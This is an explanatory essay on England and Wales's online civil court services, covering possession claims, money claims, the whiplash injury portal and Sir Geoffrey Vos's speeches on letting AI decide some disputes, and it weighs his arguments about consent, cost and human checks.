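The first online service under the new rules is for possession claims. Landlords could already claim for rent arrears through an older website, Possession Claims Online. According to the law firm Clarke Willmott, HMCTS intends to replace it with a service that also handles other kinds of possession claim. The first phase covers registered social landlords in England and community landlords in Wales, as the committee announced in *Draft practice direction for possession proceedings published* (2026). The property must be in an area served by the courts in Bradford, Caernarfon, Huddersfield or Wandsworth.

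Suppose a housing association in Bradford starts a claim on 1 October 2026 against a tenant who is behind on her rent. The steps below follow the draft practice direction of August 2026, as described in Excello Law's *Possession Claims Are Going Digital* and Propertymark's *Digital possession service set for phased launch in September 2026*. The committee warned that it might make minor changes to the draft. The final version came into force at noon on 29 September, according to Civil Litigation Brief.

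| Step | When | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the claim, upload the tenancy agreement, notice and rent statement, and pay the fee | 1 October | Landlord, guided by software |
| Fix the first hearing | On issue, for a date between 29 October and 26 November | Software |
| Send the claim to the tenant | At least 21 days before the hearing, counted from when she is treated as receiving it | The court, not the landlord |
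| Reply to the claim | Before the hearing | Tenant, online or on paper |
| Scan and upload a paper reply | When it arrives | Court staff |
| Permit a change to the claim | If the landlord asks | Judge, or possibly authorised staff |
| Update and verify the arrears | Within a day of the hearing | Landlord |
| Decide whether to order possession | At the hearing | Judge |
| Hear an appeal or enforce the order | Afterwards | Judge or bailiffs, under the CPR |

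Software sets only the hearing date by itself in this process. This is fixed-rule automation but not a machine-made decision, because it does not resolve any issue in dispute between the landlord and the tenant. At the hearing, the judge applies the same housing law as before.

Excello expects the automatic date to get cases heard considerably sooner than many courts now manage. This may be optimistic, because Part 55 of the CPR already sets much the same limits for ordinary possession claims: a hearing normally within eight weeks, at least 28 days after issue and at least 21 days after the tenant receives the papers. Any improvement would have to come from courts meeting these limits, which depends on whether a judge is free. Propertymark also points out that the timetable covers only the first hearing, and a disputed case may need another.

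The court's work can cause delay too. If the court posts the claim to the tenant, the draft treats the papers as arriving four days later. For a hearing on 26 November, the court would have to post them by 1 November to give her 21 days. That leaves an efficient office plenty of time, but a backlog like the one MPs found at Northampton would use it up, however quickly the software had chosen the hearing date.

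The landlord must have every supporting document ready when the claim begins and cannot change the claim afterwards without the court's permission. Excello presents this extra early work as the trade-off for a faster process. These rules should also help the tenant, who can see the landlord's whole case several weeks before the hearing instead of receiving new documents at the last minute.

The rule on arrears is less obviously helpful to the tenant. If the landlord does not update the arrears figure before the hearing, the one in the original claim stands. This might deter a careless landlord, who could not rely on arrears built up since October. But if the tenant had since paid off half of the debt, the old figure would be too high. She would need to bring proof of her payments and ask the judge to correct it, which is a good reason to keep a human hearing at this stage.

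### Website screens and the old rules

A tenant who defends a possession claim online will probably never read the practice direction. She will answer the questions on the screens, so the wording of those questions affects what the judge learns about her case. Astin raised this kind of problem with the accelerated possession forms.

The committee's *Minutes of meeting on 17 June 2026* record that the practice direction could refer to particular screens but that "the screen design itself cannot make rules". A working group of the committee approved the first set of screens. HMCTS must bring any substantive procedural change back to that group, though it can normally alter the language or layout without full committee approval. This arrangement should catch a harmful change to the screens, but it is less suited to the mistake Astin described, where the law changed and nobody updated the forms.

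In November 2024 the committee agreed eleven requirements for the possession service with HMCTS. The tenth was that anyone should be able to understand the live system without having to bring or defend a claim. Committee members favoured a full copy of the service that people could click through, but HMCTS worried that people might mistake it for the real service and think they had filed a claim. In June 2026 HMCTS instead demonstrated a step-by-step guide for litigants in person, which it had not yet tested with the public, and the committee told it to continue. The requirement would help tenants to prepare and advice charities to check the questions, but it would not let the public or the press follow actual cases.

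The possession service is eventually supposed to handle every kind of possession claim from start to finish, including enforcement. After the pilot, it is also supposed to become compulsory for all parties with lawyers. The first version leaves out enforcement, appeals, trespassers, accelerated claims and nearly all private landlords.

A claim in the new service still depends partly on the old rules. Excello lists costs, expert evidence, the disclosure of documents and changes of lawyer among the matters still governed by the CPR. In March 2026 the committee refused to add a general rule that the CPR would apply wherever the online rules were silent, because users would have had to work out which old rules mattered. It preferred to name the relevant CPR provisions individually and wants eventually to replace them. This approach is easier for a tenant without a lawyer, but only if the drafters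 have noticed every gap in the online rules.

### What lawyers criticised

Smith-Roberts thought it odd to start with possession, because the rules are meant to encourage early settlement. He wrote that many possession cases are impossible to settle. A common reason is that tenants fear the council will treat them as intentionally homeless if they agree to a possession order, and that they could then lose help with housing. This fear does not come from court procedure, so an online service cannot remove it.

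Briggs excluded possession claims from his online court, and a passage quoted in JUSTICE's *Solving Housing Disputes* describes "virtually unanimous support" for leaving out claims for people's homes. The committee has therefore begun with almost the only type of case that people agreed in 2016 should not go online. This conflicts only partly with the 2016 consensus, because Briggs's court would have decided many cases without a traditional hearing, whereas the possession service still brings the parties before a judge. That consensus would matter much more if the committee later used its powers to have contested possession claims decided on the documents.

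Smith-Roberts doubted that a case management system would help much unless HMCTS also employed more people to manage the cases, since court users often cannot get a sensible answer from the County Court until a judge hears their case. Staff will also have to scan whatever litigants in person send on paper. He noted that the programme appeared to have funding only until April 2027, while HMCTS planned to complete the rollout that summer. The Law Society's president, Mark Evans, welcomed the reform in the New Law Journal's *Possession rules move online* (2026) but said technology was no substitute for investment in the justice system. The committee cannot address either concern because ministers control the budget.

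The December draft included a paragraph about steering people towards the "least burdensome or least costly" way of resolving their dispute. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) objected that it did not mention a just or equitable way. Forbes's guide to the final rules lists the least burdensome and cheapest route among the rules' aims, so the committee seems to have kept the idea. The word "fairly" in the overriding objective partly addresses the objection, but an injured person whose cheapest option is a quick, low settlement has reason to want more than that word. The objection will matter more if damages claims come under the online rules.

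Some criticism concerned later stages of the reform. Resolution, an organisation of family lawyers, concluded in its *OPRC Consultation on the The Online Procedure (Core Rules and Pilot Schemes)* that the framework could work for divorcing couples but that some of its language assumed a civil dispute. The Law Society, in its *Online Procedure (Core Rules and Pilot Schemes) Rules 2026 consultation* response, supported the aim of the rules but asked for closer alignment with existing rules. The committee judged the comments broadly constructive and said its drafters would deal with most of them.

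In February 2026 committee members were unhappy to learn that HMCTS appeared to be building separate services for possession claims in the County Court and for other property cases in the tribunal. One of the eleven requirements had been a coherent route for people with closely related property disputes. Someone at the meeting asked whether the committee could refuse to make rules for two different processes, but members decided to be pragmatic and write both sets if they had to. The committee can make rules for HMCTS's software but evidently has limited influence over what HMCTS builds.

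### The 2025 consultation and generative AI

The committee's plans for AI come from a different part of its work. In July 2025 it consulted on an "inclusion framework" of standards to make digital services usable by everyone, and a "pre-action model" for services that people use before they start a court case, such as legal information websites, advice services and online mediation. The *OPRC Public Engagement Document* says that most people's biggest difficulty is finding the right service among the many online. The committee hoped to connect the services into one system, alongside "the appropriate adoption of artificial intelligence".

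The builder's customer from the earlier example might describe her bad kitchen to an advice service, then send the same information to a mediation service and, if mediation failed, to the court, without retyping it. AI could help at each stage, by identifying her legal problem or suggesting a settlement. None of this would be a machine-made decision, because she could reject the advice or the settlement and still go to a judge.

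The consultation also covered generative AI, which produces new text or images, and "human fallback and override". In ordinary usage, fallback and override are separate protections. A fallback gives people a human to turn to when the software cannot help them, while an override lets a human change what the software has done. Fallback matters more for an advice service. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that she is too late to claim, there is no decision to override, and she may give up. She needs some reason to doubt the answer and to know that she can ask a person. An override becomes important when the output itself has consequences, for instance if a service closes her case because it has misread a document.

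In January 2026 the committee heard that earlier work on a chatbot for separating families had passed to the Justice AI Unit, which was preparing advice for ministers on what to do next. The Ministry of Justice also had an online tool, the Child Arrangement Planner, which prompts parents to agree practical arrangements for their children. The ministry expected to open it to the public in early 2026.

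### The voluntary code of practice

The standards proposed in the 2025 consultation would not bind private providers directly. But according to Legal Futures' *OPRC consults on inclusion framework and pre-action model*, compliance "may in due course be made a formal requirement" for providers that want to win public contracts, appear on official lists of services, or connect their software to HMCTS's systems. The last could be a strong incentive, because a mediation service that can send cases straight to the court has an advantage over one that cannot.

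By June 2026 the committee was more cautious. It discussed how users could identify reliable services, perhaps from a list or through accreditation, but noted that this needed careful language and thought about the government's role. It supported developing standards that providers could follow voluntarily or certify for themselves "for the time being". Vos was about to meet the Lord Chancellor and the courts minister, and they were expected to discuss legislation and AI. The committee thought it needed to understand the government's position before settling some of its plans. Members also wanted to take account of increasingly capable AI and thought they might need expert help.

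The statement of 30 July 2026 announced a voluntary code of practice. It will contain standards on inclusion, on technology and data, and on the "responsible and ethical use of AI". The committee hopes that every provider in the Digital Justice System will follow it, including those that help people settle early. It will publish the code with its formal response to the consultation that closed in September 2025. The statement included neither a draft nor a publication date.

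The code will not be legally binding. An AI service that ignored it and gave poor advice might lose some credibility but would not break any procedural rule. Voluntary standards may be sensible while the committee is still looking for expertise and the technology is changing quickly. They would also help charities and small firms that want to use AI responsibly but do not know where to start, although the providers most likely to follow the standards are probably those that are already careful.

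The committee could enforce the AI standards more strongly by using section 24 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* to make compliance a condition of approval for services that pass information to the court. Someone would then have to inspect the services and withdraw approval from those that don't meet the standards, but the July statement did not propose a body to do that.

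## Decisions already made without a judge in money and injury claims

The County Court entered 1,118,000 default judgments in 2025, about 21 for every trial, according to the Ministry of Justice. Legally qualified staff make some procedural decisions in defended claims. In road accident cases, a fixed tariff sets the compensation for whiplash, and insurers and injured people settle about 25,000 claims a quarter through a website. None of these processes uses AI to weigh a contested case, and a judge still has to decide if the two sides disagree about what happened and neither gives way.

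### Online Civil Money Claims, step by step

Online Civil Money Claims is the HMCTS website where the builder from the earlier example could claim his £2,000. It went live in March 2018, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction update 103*. It is still formally a pilot and runs under Practice Direction 51R.

| Step | Who acts | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Issue the claim | Software or staff | A completed form and a fee |
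| Admit, dispute or ignore the claim | Defendant | Her own choice |
| Enter default judgment on request | Software or staff | Whether she replied in time |
| Consider a default judgment that needs a formal application | Legal adviser or judge | The facts of the application |
| Mediate a small claim | HMCTS mediator | Whether both sides agree |
| Give directions | Legal adviser or judge | What evidence and time the case needs |
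| Decide the dispute | Judge | Evidence and law |

The table uses the phrase "software or staff" because the practice direction often assigns a task to "the court", which could mean either. The difference matters little to the defendant, since neither software nor staff have any discretion. For example, under the Ministry of Justice rules, a claim normally leaves the service as soon as it starts if both sides have lawyers but the defendant's lawyer has not registered with HMCTS's online system.

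Under the Ministry of Justice's *182nd Update* (2025), a defendant who has admitted the debt must apply for permission to withdraw the admission. The same changes let litigants in person make applications online, and normally require parties with lawyers to do so. A claimant who wants to make a repayment plan easier for the defendant must still send a paper form, and the claim then leaves the online service.

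Most claimants get default judgment by request, but some have to make a formal application. Until May 2026, applying took the claim out of the online service. The Ministry of Justice's *194th Update* (2026) now keeps most of these claims online but removes those where the defendant has a mental health crisis moratorium, a legal pause on debt collection during crisis treatment. A fixed rule can therefore protect vulnerable defendants as well as penalise those who respond late, but the protection depends on somebody telling the court about the moratorium.

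If the customer disputes the claim, mediation comes next. In 2020 a claimant could refuse it, and under the Ministry of Justice's *125th Update* a legal adviser or judge could then move on to directions. Most small money claims now have to go to mediation. The official median wait, 41 weeks for April to June 2026, covers only small claims that reach trial, so it excludes those settled at mediation.

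If mediation fails, a legal adviser or judge reads both sides' questionnaires and gives directions. Legal advisers did this first, subject to a £300 threshold, and the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction update 114* added judges in February 2020. Two months later, its *Practice Direction update 119* let judges give directions online whatever the claim's value, and let legal advisers do so whichever court the parties preferred. A legal adviser might therefore set the builder's deadline for sending in his photographs, but a judge would decide what they proved.

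### Legal advisers and reconsideration by a judge

Legal advisers are lawyers on the court's staff, like the case officers in Briggs's final plan. vLex's *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2020* (2020) shows that, under the rules on charging orders, they can be solicitors, barristers or chartered legal executives. A charging order secures an unpaid judgment against the debtor's property. Legal advisers can give directions, deal with some applications and make some decisions about charging orders.

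A party who dislikes a legal adviser's decision can ask a judge to reconsider it. The time limit varies with the type of case:

- For a charging order, any interested person has 14 days from receiving notice of the decision or becoming aware of it, under *Reconsideration of a decision made by a legal adviser* (2023).
- In the Damages Claims Pilot, a separate online service for compensation claims, Ministry of Justice rules allow seven days from notification of a decision on an online application. The party must make the request through the service itself.

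In a charging order case, a request to reconsider the legal adviser's decision goes to a district judge, who has the same powers as if no legal adviser had been involved. The person may explain what is wrong with the decision but does not have to, and the judge may reconsider it without a hearing. This is close to the fresh decision by a judge that Briggs preferred, but the person must still notice the legal adviser's decision and act quickly. The charging order rule is more lenient towards someone who missed a letter, since the time limit can run from when she finds out about the decision.

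The ministry's quarterly bulletin counts claims, judgments and trials but not requests for reconsideration. A count would be useful but hard to interpret by itself, because few requests could mean that the legal advisers make good decisions or that people don't know they can ask.

### An unpaid £2,000 invoice

Suppose the builder claims his £2,000 online, the customer does not reply within the 14 days, and he asks for default judgment on the website. The court checks that no reply has arrived and orders her to pay the £2,000, plus the court fee and any interest he claimed. The housing charity Shelter's guide *Defendant's application to set aside a default judgment* explains that the court "does not consider the merits of the claim", so nobody asks whether he finished the kitchen. If software enters the judgment, the decision is made by a machine, but it needs only a fixed rule.

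The judgment stays on a public register for six years unless she pays within a month, and lenders use the register to make credit decisions. Registry Trust's *Q2 2026 Quarterly Statistics Book* (2026) reports that the median new judgment against a consumer in England and Wales was £602 in April to June 2026, and that about 81% were for £2,000 or less. The builder may still not get his money. About 88% of the judgments on the register, which also covers Scotland, Ireland and some islands, remain unpaid. That figure overstates how often winners go unpaid, because judgments that debtors pay within a month are removed from the register.

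Suppose the court sent the claim to the customer's old address and she learns of the judgment when a bank refuses her a loan. She can apply to set the judgment aside, which means cancelling it and reopening the case. The court must do this if it entered the judgment wrongly, for example before her time to reply had run out. Otherwise she must normally show a real prospect of defending the claim, and the judge considers how promptly she applied. Exall (2026) explains in *Setting aside judgment* that the judge then applies the "Denton" criteria, the courts' general test for excusing a failure to follow the rules. The criteria are how serious the failure was, why it happened and all the other circumstances.

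Photographs of badly fitted cupboards might show that the customer has a real defence, but she could still lose the application if she waited six months after hearing from the bank. If she succeeds, the claim resumes and the parties go on to mediation, directions and perhaps a trial. She can therefore get a human decision on a judgment that may have been automatic, but she has to apply for it and explain why she did not respond.

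It is hard to find out how often courts set default judgments aside. In 2001 a minister told Parliament that the figures were not "readily identifiable" and would have to come from individual court files (Hansard, *HC Deb 10 December 2001 vol 376 c626W*). Registry Trust recorded 32,849 cancellations in April to June 2026, against 370,871 new judgments. That is about nine cancellations for every 100 new judgments, but the rate of judgments set aside must be lower, because cancellations also include debts that people paid within a month.

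A low rate would not prove that nearly all default judgments were right. Some defendants owe the money and have no defence, but others may not know that they can apply, or may not think it worth paying a court fee to contest a judgment for £283, the most common amount for a new consumer judgment.

### The Official Injury Claim portal

Official Injury Claim is a website for injury claims after road accidents, run by the Motor Insurers' Bureau for the Ministry of Justice. It opened on 31 May 2021 for injuries valued at less than £5,000, as part of reforms that also introduced the whiplash tariff and banned settling whiplash claims without medical evidence.

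The injured person or their lawyer enters the details of the accident. The other driver's insurer says whether it accepts liability, meaning legal responsibility for the accident. A medical expert then reports on the injury, and the insurer makes an offer. The injured person can accept it, ask for more or go to court. Software passes on the documents and applies some deadlines, but the insurer, the medical expert and the injured person make the main decisions.

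The portal received about 239,000 claims in the year to June 2026. That is most of the market, since Legal Futures' *Motor injury claims and OIC activity fall to new low* reported a total of 282,428 motor injury claims in 2025. Official Injury Claim's quarterly report, *Claims data* (2026), can be used to compare people with and without lawyers.

| April–June 2026, unless stated | Without a lawyer | With a lawyer |
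|---|---|---|
| New claims | 7,184 (12.6%) | 49,628 (87.4%) |
| Insurer admitted full liability | 89% of decisions | 76% of decisions |
| Average time to settle, June 2026 | 173 days | 386 days |
| Claimant asked for an exceptional uplift | 38% | 24% |
| Average tariff payment since launch | £750 | £748 |

People with and without lawyers receive almost identical tariff payments, which suggests that fixed amounts protect people who can't negotiate. But the two groups may have different kinds of injury, and the averages leave out legal fees, so the table does not show who ends up with more money. Few people claim through the portal without a lawyer. The share who did so was just under 10% in the portal's first three months, according to Legal Futures' *More than 90% of OIC claims brought by lawyers*, and has risen only slightly since.

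The overall average settlement time is a poor guide to how fast an ordinary claim moves, because it partly depends on when law firms close old files. It was 45 days in the portal's first three months, when only the quickest claims had had time to finish. In June 2025 it jumped to 609 days, which Legal Futures' *Average settlement time in whiplash portal shoots up to 609 days* attributes to lawyers closing a batch of old files. In April to June 2026 it was 367 days.

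### What the whiplash tariff decides

In this scheme, whiplash means a soft-tissue injury to the neck, back or shoulder. The tariff sets compensation by how long the injury lasts, with slightly higher amounts for people who also have a minor psychological injury such as anxiety. A judge can add up to 20% if the injury or the person's circumstances are exceptional.

A driver who was hit from behind in April 2025 and had neck pain for five months would get £495, or £520 if he also had some anxiety. These amounts come from the original 2021 tariff, because the higher amounts introduced in 2025 cover only accidents from 31 May that year. His injury falls in the band for whiplash lasting more than three months and up to six, which accounts for nearly half of the portal's tariff settlements.

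Looking up the £495 is easy, but a medical expert first has to decide, partly from what the driver says, that the pain lasted five months. If the expert had put the recovery at seven months, the payment would have been £840. A disagreement over a few weeks, which the tariff cannot settle, can therefore change the payment by £345.

Insurers do challenge the experts. Stuart Hancock of Carpenters, the law firm with the most claims in the portal, complained in 2025 that insurers often called an expert "wrong" without producing evidence and routinely offered less than the tariff. He also described a claimant who needed a £4,000 report from an eye surgeon, of which the insurer would have to pay only £750. Carpenters makes money from these claims, so it is not neutral. But the complaint about low offers deserves attention, because a fixed tariff should have ended most bargaining over the amount.

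The 20% uplift is another matter of judgment. For the driver, it would be worth at most £99. Claimants asked for an uplift in a quarter of new claims in April to June 2026, but fewer than 2% of all settlements since the launch have included one. Insurers evidently disagree with many claimants about whether their injuries are exceptional.

### Liability and other injuries

The tariff applies only if the other driver was responsible. The insurer that would have to pay is the first to consider this. Insurers accepted at least part of the liability in 79% of the 36,409 decisions they made from April to June 2026. They denied it in 5,703 claims, and in another 2,074 they disputed whether the accident had caused the injury.

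A claimant can take a denial to court, where the insurer's view does not bind the judge, but many seem to do nothing. At the end of June 2026 the portal held 32,697 dormant claims in which the insurer had rejected liability and the claimant had not chosen a next step. They had been dormant for an average of 586 days. These claims close three years and three months after the accident unless someone starts court proceedings. Some were presumably weak, but in the others the opposing insurer's decision becomes final because nobody challenges it.

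An insurer's failure to respond can also decide an issue against it. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Official Injury Claim (OIC) Advisory Group meeting* (2026), a medical report sometimes doesn't address the insurer's version of events, which leaves the insurer with too little information to make an offer. The insurer then has 20 days to admit or deny causation. If it denies causation, the claim leaves the portal. If it does neither, causation is "automatically admitted". This resembles a default judgment, except that the party who misses the deadline is a company that handles such claims every day. The Ministry of Justice's minutes of an earlier *Official Injury Claim (OIC) Advisory Group meeting* describe a simpler rule that automatically closes claims awaiting withdrawal after 60 days of inactivity.

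The biggest gap in the tariff is that it doesn't cover injuries other than whiplash. Only 26.5% of the claims in April to June 2026 fell entirely within the tariff, while 69.5% combined whiplash with another injury, such as a hurt knee or wrist. This limits how far the tariff supports Vos's later suggestion that AI could set injury damages, because it leaves out the harder part of most claims.

Suppose the driver also hurt his knee. The tariff has no figure for it, so the two sides have to compare it with past awards. Since launch, claimants with lawyers have received an average of £1,073 for injuries outside the tariff. With his £495, that would make £1,568. But the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that a judge should then consider reducing the total, because both sums may compensate him for the same pain or the same weeks when he could not play football. How much is taken off depends on how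 the injuries affected him, and a judge decides if he and the insurer cannot agree. In April to June 2026, 5,654 claims left the portal for court, while 24,961 settled.

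## Sir Geoffrey Vos's proposal that AI decide some civil disputes

If a driver and an insurer cannot agree on compensation for the driver's injured knee, a judge has to decide. Vos expected AI to take over some decisions of this kind. In a series of speeches between June 2023 and August 2026, while he was Master of the Rolls, he went from suggesting that AI might take a few "very minor" decisions to calling it inevitable that AI would decide cases in some fields. His conditions also changed, and by 2026 he insisted that courts should not impose a machine-made decision on anyone who had not agreed to one. He never set out a detailed scheme, so his "proposal" is a collection of predictions, examples and conditions. As of early December 2026, no court in England and Wales has adopted it.

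### Which disputes AI might decide

The earliest of these speeches, Vos's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2023), was an online talk to the Law Society of Scotland on 14 June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He said that AI might at some stage take some decisions within the digital justice system he was helping to build. He set two conditions. The parties would have to know which decisions came from judges and which from machines, and they would always have to be able to appeal to a human judge. He thought that people might come to trust machines with commercial and compensation disputes sooner than many expected, but that they were unlikely ever to accept a machine's decision about something as personal as a child's welfare.

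He developed this contrast on 27 November 2024 in the Blackstone lecture at Oxford, *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* He placed legal decisions on a spectrum from "broadly mechanical" ones, such as the amount of a pension or compensation for an injury or lost earnings, to "peculiarly human" ones, such as whether to remove a child from its parents or switch off a life support machine. In between he put more complex legal advice and judgments, where he expected AI to produce answers that lawyers and judges would struggle to check. How far along the spectrum AI should go would depend on public confidence, the cost of using humans instead, and human rights.

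The spectrum mostly sorts cases by how much empathy they need, which leaves out the difficulty of deciding whom to believe. The £2,000 dispute between the builder and his customer needs little empathy, so it would sit towards the mechanical end. But if each says the other is lying about what they agreed, there is no formula for choosing between their accounts.

One case can also contain both kinds of decision. In *Innovations in the Housing Sector*, a speech to housing lawyers on 4 December 2025, Vos said that AI was "ideally suited" to sorting out complicated payment records in rent disputes. He was sure that "many property disputes" could suit machine-made decisions. He left for future discussion whether society would want a machine to decide if people could stay in their homes. AI might therefore work out what the tenant in Bradford owed, while a judge decided whether to evict her.

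Vos soon became less sure that people would want humans to make the most emotive decisions. In the Blackstone lecture he had said that most people would find it inconceivable for society to let machines make such decisions. But some of the Oxford academics in the audience disagreed, as he recalled in his *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025) at a LawtechUK event on 5 February 2025. They thought that parents facing the loss of a child might prefer not to have a human decide. "I don't know who is right," he said.

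Vos had conceded a point only about what people would accept. He did not go on to recommend that AI decide child protection cases, and a year later he still argued that humans must be central to final decisions affecting people's lives. But the academics' point weakens the spectrum as a guide to public opinion, because a parent who fears a prejudiced judge may be much keener for a machine to decide than a driver in a dispute over a knee injury.

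### The argument from cost and delay

Vos's argument was mainly economic. He gave one of its fullest versions in *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (2026), delivered at the Old Bailey on 4 February. He said that England and Wales had some 15 million disputes a year and that people now expected justice to be equally available to rich and poor, but that no system could spend as much on the smallest disputes as on the largest. He thought most people would accept a "rougher and readier" solution for a dispute about £50 than for one about millions, and would actively want machines to decide their minor disputes once they understood how much faster and cheaper this would be.

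The 15 million is Vos's own estimate, and it includes quarrels with utility companies and online sellers. The County Court received about 1.9 million claims in 2025, so on his figure most disputes never reach it. This supports his argument in one respect. Without AI, many of these people would get no decision at all, because a court case would cost them more than they could win.

He also assumed that AI would become at least as reliable as human judges. In 2023 Vos described a New York lawyer who relied on six bogus cases from ChatGPT. By February 2026 he thought it "pointless to dwell upon the hallucinations of today", since they would probably soon disappear. AI models have improved enough since 2023 to make that prediction more plausible. But a model that no longer invents cases could still misjudge which witness to believe. Vos also admitted in August 2026 that most countries had not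 yet built or tested the specialised models that courts would need.

Vos went further in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (2026), a lecture to law teachers in Exeter on 16 April. Looking 15 or 20 years ahead, he said that basic economics would make it inevitable for machines to inform or direct routine judicial decisions. Courts would at first use the machines only if the parties agreed, but acceptance would "rapidly become routine" as people saw that they could get answers to "run-of-the-mill legal questions" much more quickly and cheaply. On 30 April he repeated the prediction to Scottish judges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), this time saying that acceptance would "rapidly become automatic".

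The courts may have fewer routine questions to decide than this suggests, because most easy claims end in default judgment or settlement before trial. AI could still help with the rest, but Vos's argument is strongest for questions with settled answers, which take up less of a judge's time than the number of claims implies.

### eBay, younger people and public acceptance

Vos often cited eBay as evidence that people would accept machine-made decisions. He told the Old Bailey audience that the company claimed to resolve 60 million disputes a year, within 48 hours and free of charge. By August 2026 he was giving the time as 24 hours and saying that eBay reportedly resolved 90% of the disputes without human intervention.

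Even the 90% figure is weak evidence that people accept machine judgments. A dispute can end without human intervention by eBay because the seller agrees to a refund, in which case no machine has to decide between two accounts.

Vos also said in Edinburgh that younger people did not share older lawyers' hostility to quicker and cheaper decisions by machines, and did not see why justice had to come from "dusty court rooms". He cited no survey of what they thought about AI judges, though he may well be right about their impatience with formality. Someone willing to let AI settle a dispute over a pair of trainers might not want it to decide a claim about losing their job.

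Vos said in several speeches that although AI could make these decisions quickly, people may take days or months to understand an unwelcome outcome and come to terms with it. They would still need human lawyers to explain it. This reduces the saving somewhat, since a driver who gets a disappointing award in two minutes may then pay a solicitor to check it.

### Why a human check might not be enough

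Vos doubted that having AI draft decisions for judges to check would last as a compromise. In the Blackstone lecture, he asked how a judge could check a judgment that AI had written in minutes without doing days or even weeks of work. Proper checking would remove much of the saving, but without it AI would in effect be making the decision.

Vos credited part of this argument to Marc Clément, who presides over an administrative court in Lyon. Clément had pointed out that officials could easily get round laws against fully automated decisions by having a person sign a machine-prepared list of hundreds of decisions. In Sydney in August 2026, Vos gave a similar example of a judge who receives 1,000 recommended decisions and approves them under time pressure.

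This is a serious objection to relying on a signature as a safeguard, but checking a decision does not always take as long as making it. If AI valued the driver's knee injury and listed the five most similar awards, a judge might spot a bad comparison within minutes. The problem is worst for long judgments with complicated evidence, so the argument for removing the judge is weakest in the simple cases where Vos thought machines should start.

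### Setting damages for an injury

Vos's most frequent example was compensation for injuries. In *What a difference a year makes*, a speech to the Legal Geek conference on 15 October 2025, he complained that "nobody can really tell me why" AI should not assess it from past cases. He said the task would take AI a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be about two years.

Suppose the driver and the insurer agree on £495 for his neck, but he asks for £1,073 for his knee and the insurer offers £700. If both agreed to let AI decide, it could read the medical report, find awards for similar knee injuries and choose a figure for this one. It could then reduce the total if the two payments compensated him twice for the same pain. With £373 in dispute, he might well prefer a decision that afternoon to a hearing many months later.

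The comparison between two minutes and two years is not quite fair, because the two minutes cover only the final assessment. Whether a judge or an AI sets the damages, somebody must first examine the driver, write the report and perhaps wait to see whether the knee recovers. The official median wait for larger claims is also closer to one year than two, although it counts only the time from issue to trial. AI could remove the wait for a judge, but the driver would still have to wait for the evidence.

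Vos called the assessment of damages "very much a mechanical or algorithmic exercise" once a machine had access to all the relevant recent cases. This fairly describes searching thousands of past awards for similar injuries, which AI could probably do more thoroughly than a busy district judge. It fits less well when the parties dispute the injury itself. Past cases cannot show whether a driver's neck hurt for five months or seven, and deciding how far two injuries overlapped in his daily life requires judgment.

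Vos later added two harder examples in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), given in Sydney on 18 August. He thought that damages for medical negligence and the valuation of shares in disputes between a company's majority and minority shareholders could also be "largely algorithmic". But compensation for a baby injured at birth may depend on how long the child will live and what care she will need for decades, and the value of a private company's shares may depend on its expected profits. The two sides' experts often disagree about these assumptions, although the arithmetic is easy once someone has chosen them.

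One side might also refuse to use the AI. An insurer with thousands of claims could compare the AI's awards with judges' awards and accept the AI only where it expected to save money, while the driver would be making the choice for the first time. Unless somebody independent published the comparison, the insurer would have information that the driver lacked when deciding whether to agree.

At Legal Geek, Vos gave three reasons for hesitating despite his own example. A judicial decision is people's last resort, so a mistake that survives an appeal usually stands. Machines may never fully reproduce human empathy and insight. And AI would decide cases using information from one point in time, which might stop the law from developing. This last concern applies even to injury damages, because judges set awards by looking at earlier ones. If AI set most new awards, it would eventually be comparing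 cases with its own past figures. Judges would have to keep deciding some cases to prevent this.

### The Club des Juristes report

In both April 2026 lectures, Vos cited a report from the Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, to support the injury example. Its title translates as "Artificial intelligence and civil justice: perspectives and ambitions". In Vos's translation, the report recommended considering AI and other algorithmic systems for "compensation litigation", for example over personal injuries.

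The recommendation gives limited support to machine-made decisions. The French original, which Vos printed in a footnote, says that using these systems is "à considérer", or worth considering, but does not say who would make the decision. A court could follow the recommendation by giving judges a program that suggested a range of damages, in which case the decisions would be machine-assisted rather than machine-made. Vos said that the report had "bolstered" his views. It shows that lawyers in another country also thought injury compensation was a natural place to use AI, but not that they wanted to replace the judge.

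### Consent and legislation

Vos changed his mind about consent, saying in the Blackstone lecture that requiring it for automated decisions "would serve no practical purpose" because organisations could obtain it as routinely as websites do for cookies. He also thought that telling people in advance would not solve the problem, although this had been one of his two conditions in 2023. He wondered instead whether there should be a new fundamental right to have a human give real consideration to decisions that needed empathy or emotional intelligence.

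By 2026 consent had become Vos's main safeguard. In Edinburgh he said that people should give up a human judge's decision only "with their eyes open", with fully informed consent, and after Parliament had carefully debated and changed the law. In Sydney he said that resisting autonomous decisions by machines without such consent was essential to the rule of law.

This fits awkwardly with his prediction that acceptance would become automatic. If the driver clicks "agree" because everyone does, his consent is much like the cookie consent that Vos had dismissed. The difference in context partly answers this objection. In 2024 Vos was talking about automated decisions generally, including those of governments and businesses, where a person may have no real alternative, whereas a litigant who refuses the machine can still wait for a judge. But if the wait is a year and the machine takes minutes,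 the choice is not very free, and the litigant's consent means less as court delays get worse.

Vos also changed his view of Article 6. In 2024 he doubted that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal would protect people from AI decisions, because AI might one day prove fair and impartial. In Sydney he said that AI could "probably never" count as such a tribunal, though he accepted that others disagreed. This may explain why consent became more important to him, since people who agreed to an AI decision would be giving up a right rather than receiving a different kind of court hearing.

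Vos thought that the courts would need new legislation before AI could decide cases, whatever Article 6 means. He said the right to a human judicial decision was so deeply entrenched that changing it would "incontrovertibly require legislation". Vos chaired the committee that can make rules under the 2022 Act for cases "disposed of by electronic means", and he evidently did not think that those words already allowed it to let AI decide contested claims.

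### Private arbitration

Arbitration is different because the parties choose a private decision-maker by contract. On 4 June 2026, Vos told arbitration specialists in *AI in Arbitration* (2026) that businesses could agree to let a machine make the final decision in their disputes, just as they could agree which country's law applied. He was not unduly worried by this, but was more concerned about what would happen when a machine got a decision wrong, "as it surely will". He noted that the losing party might challenge the award in court as contrary to public policy.

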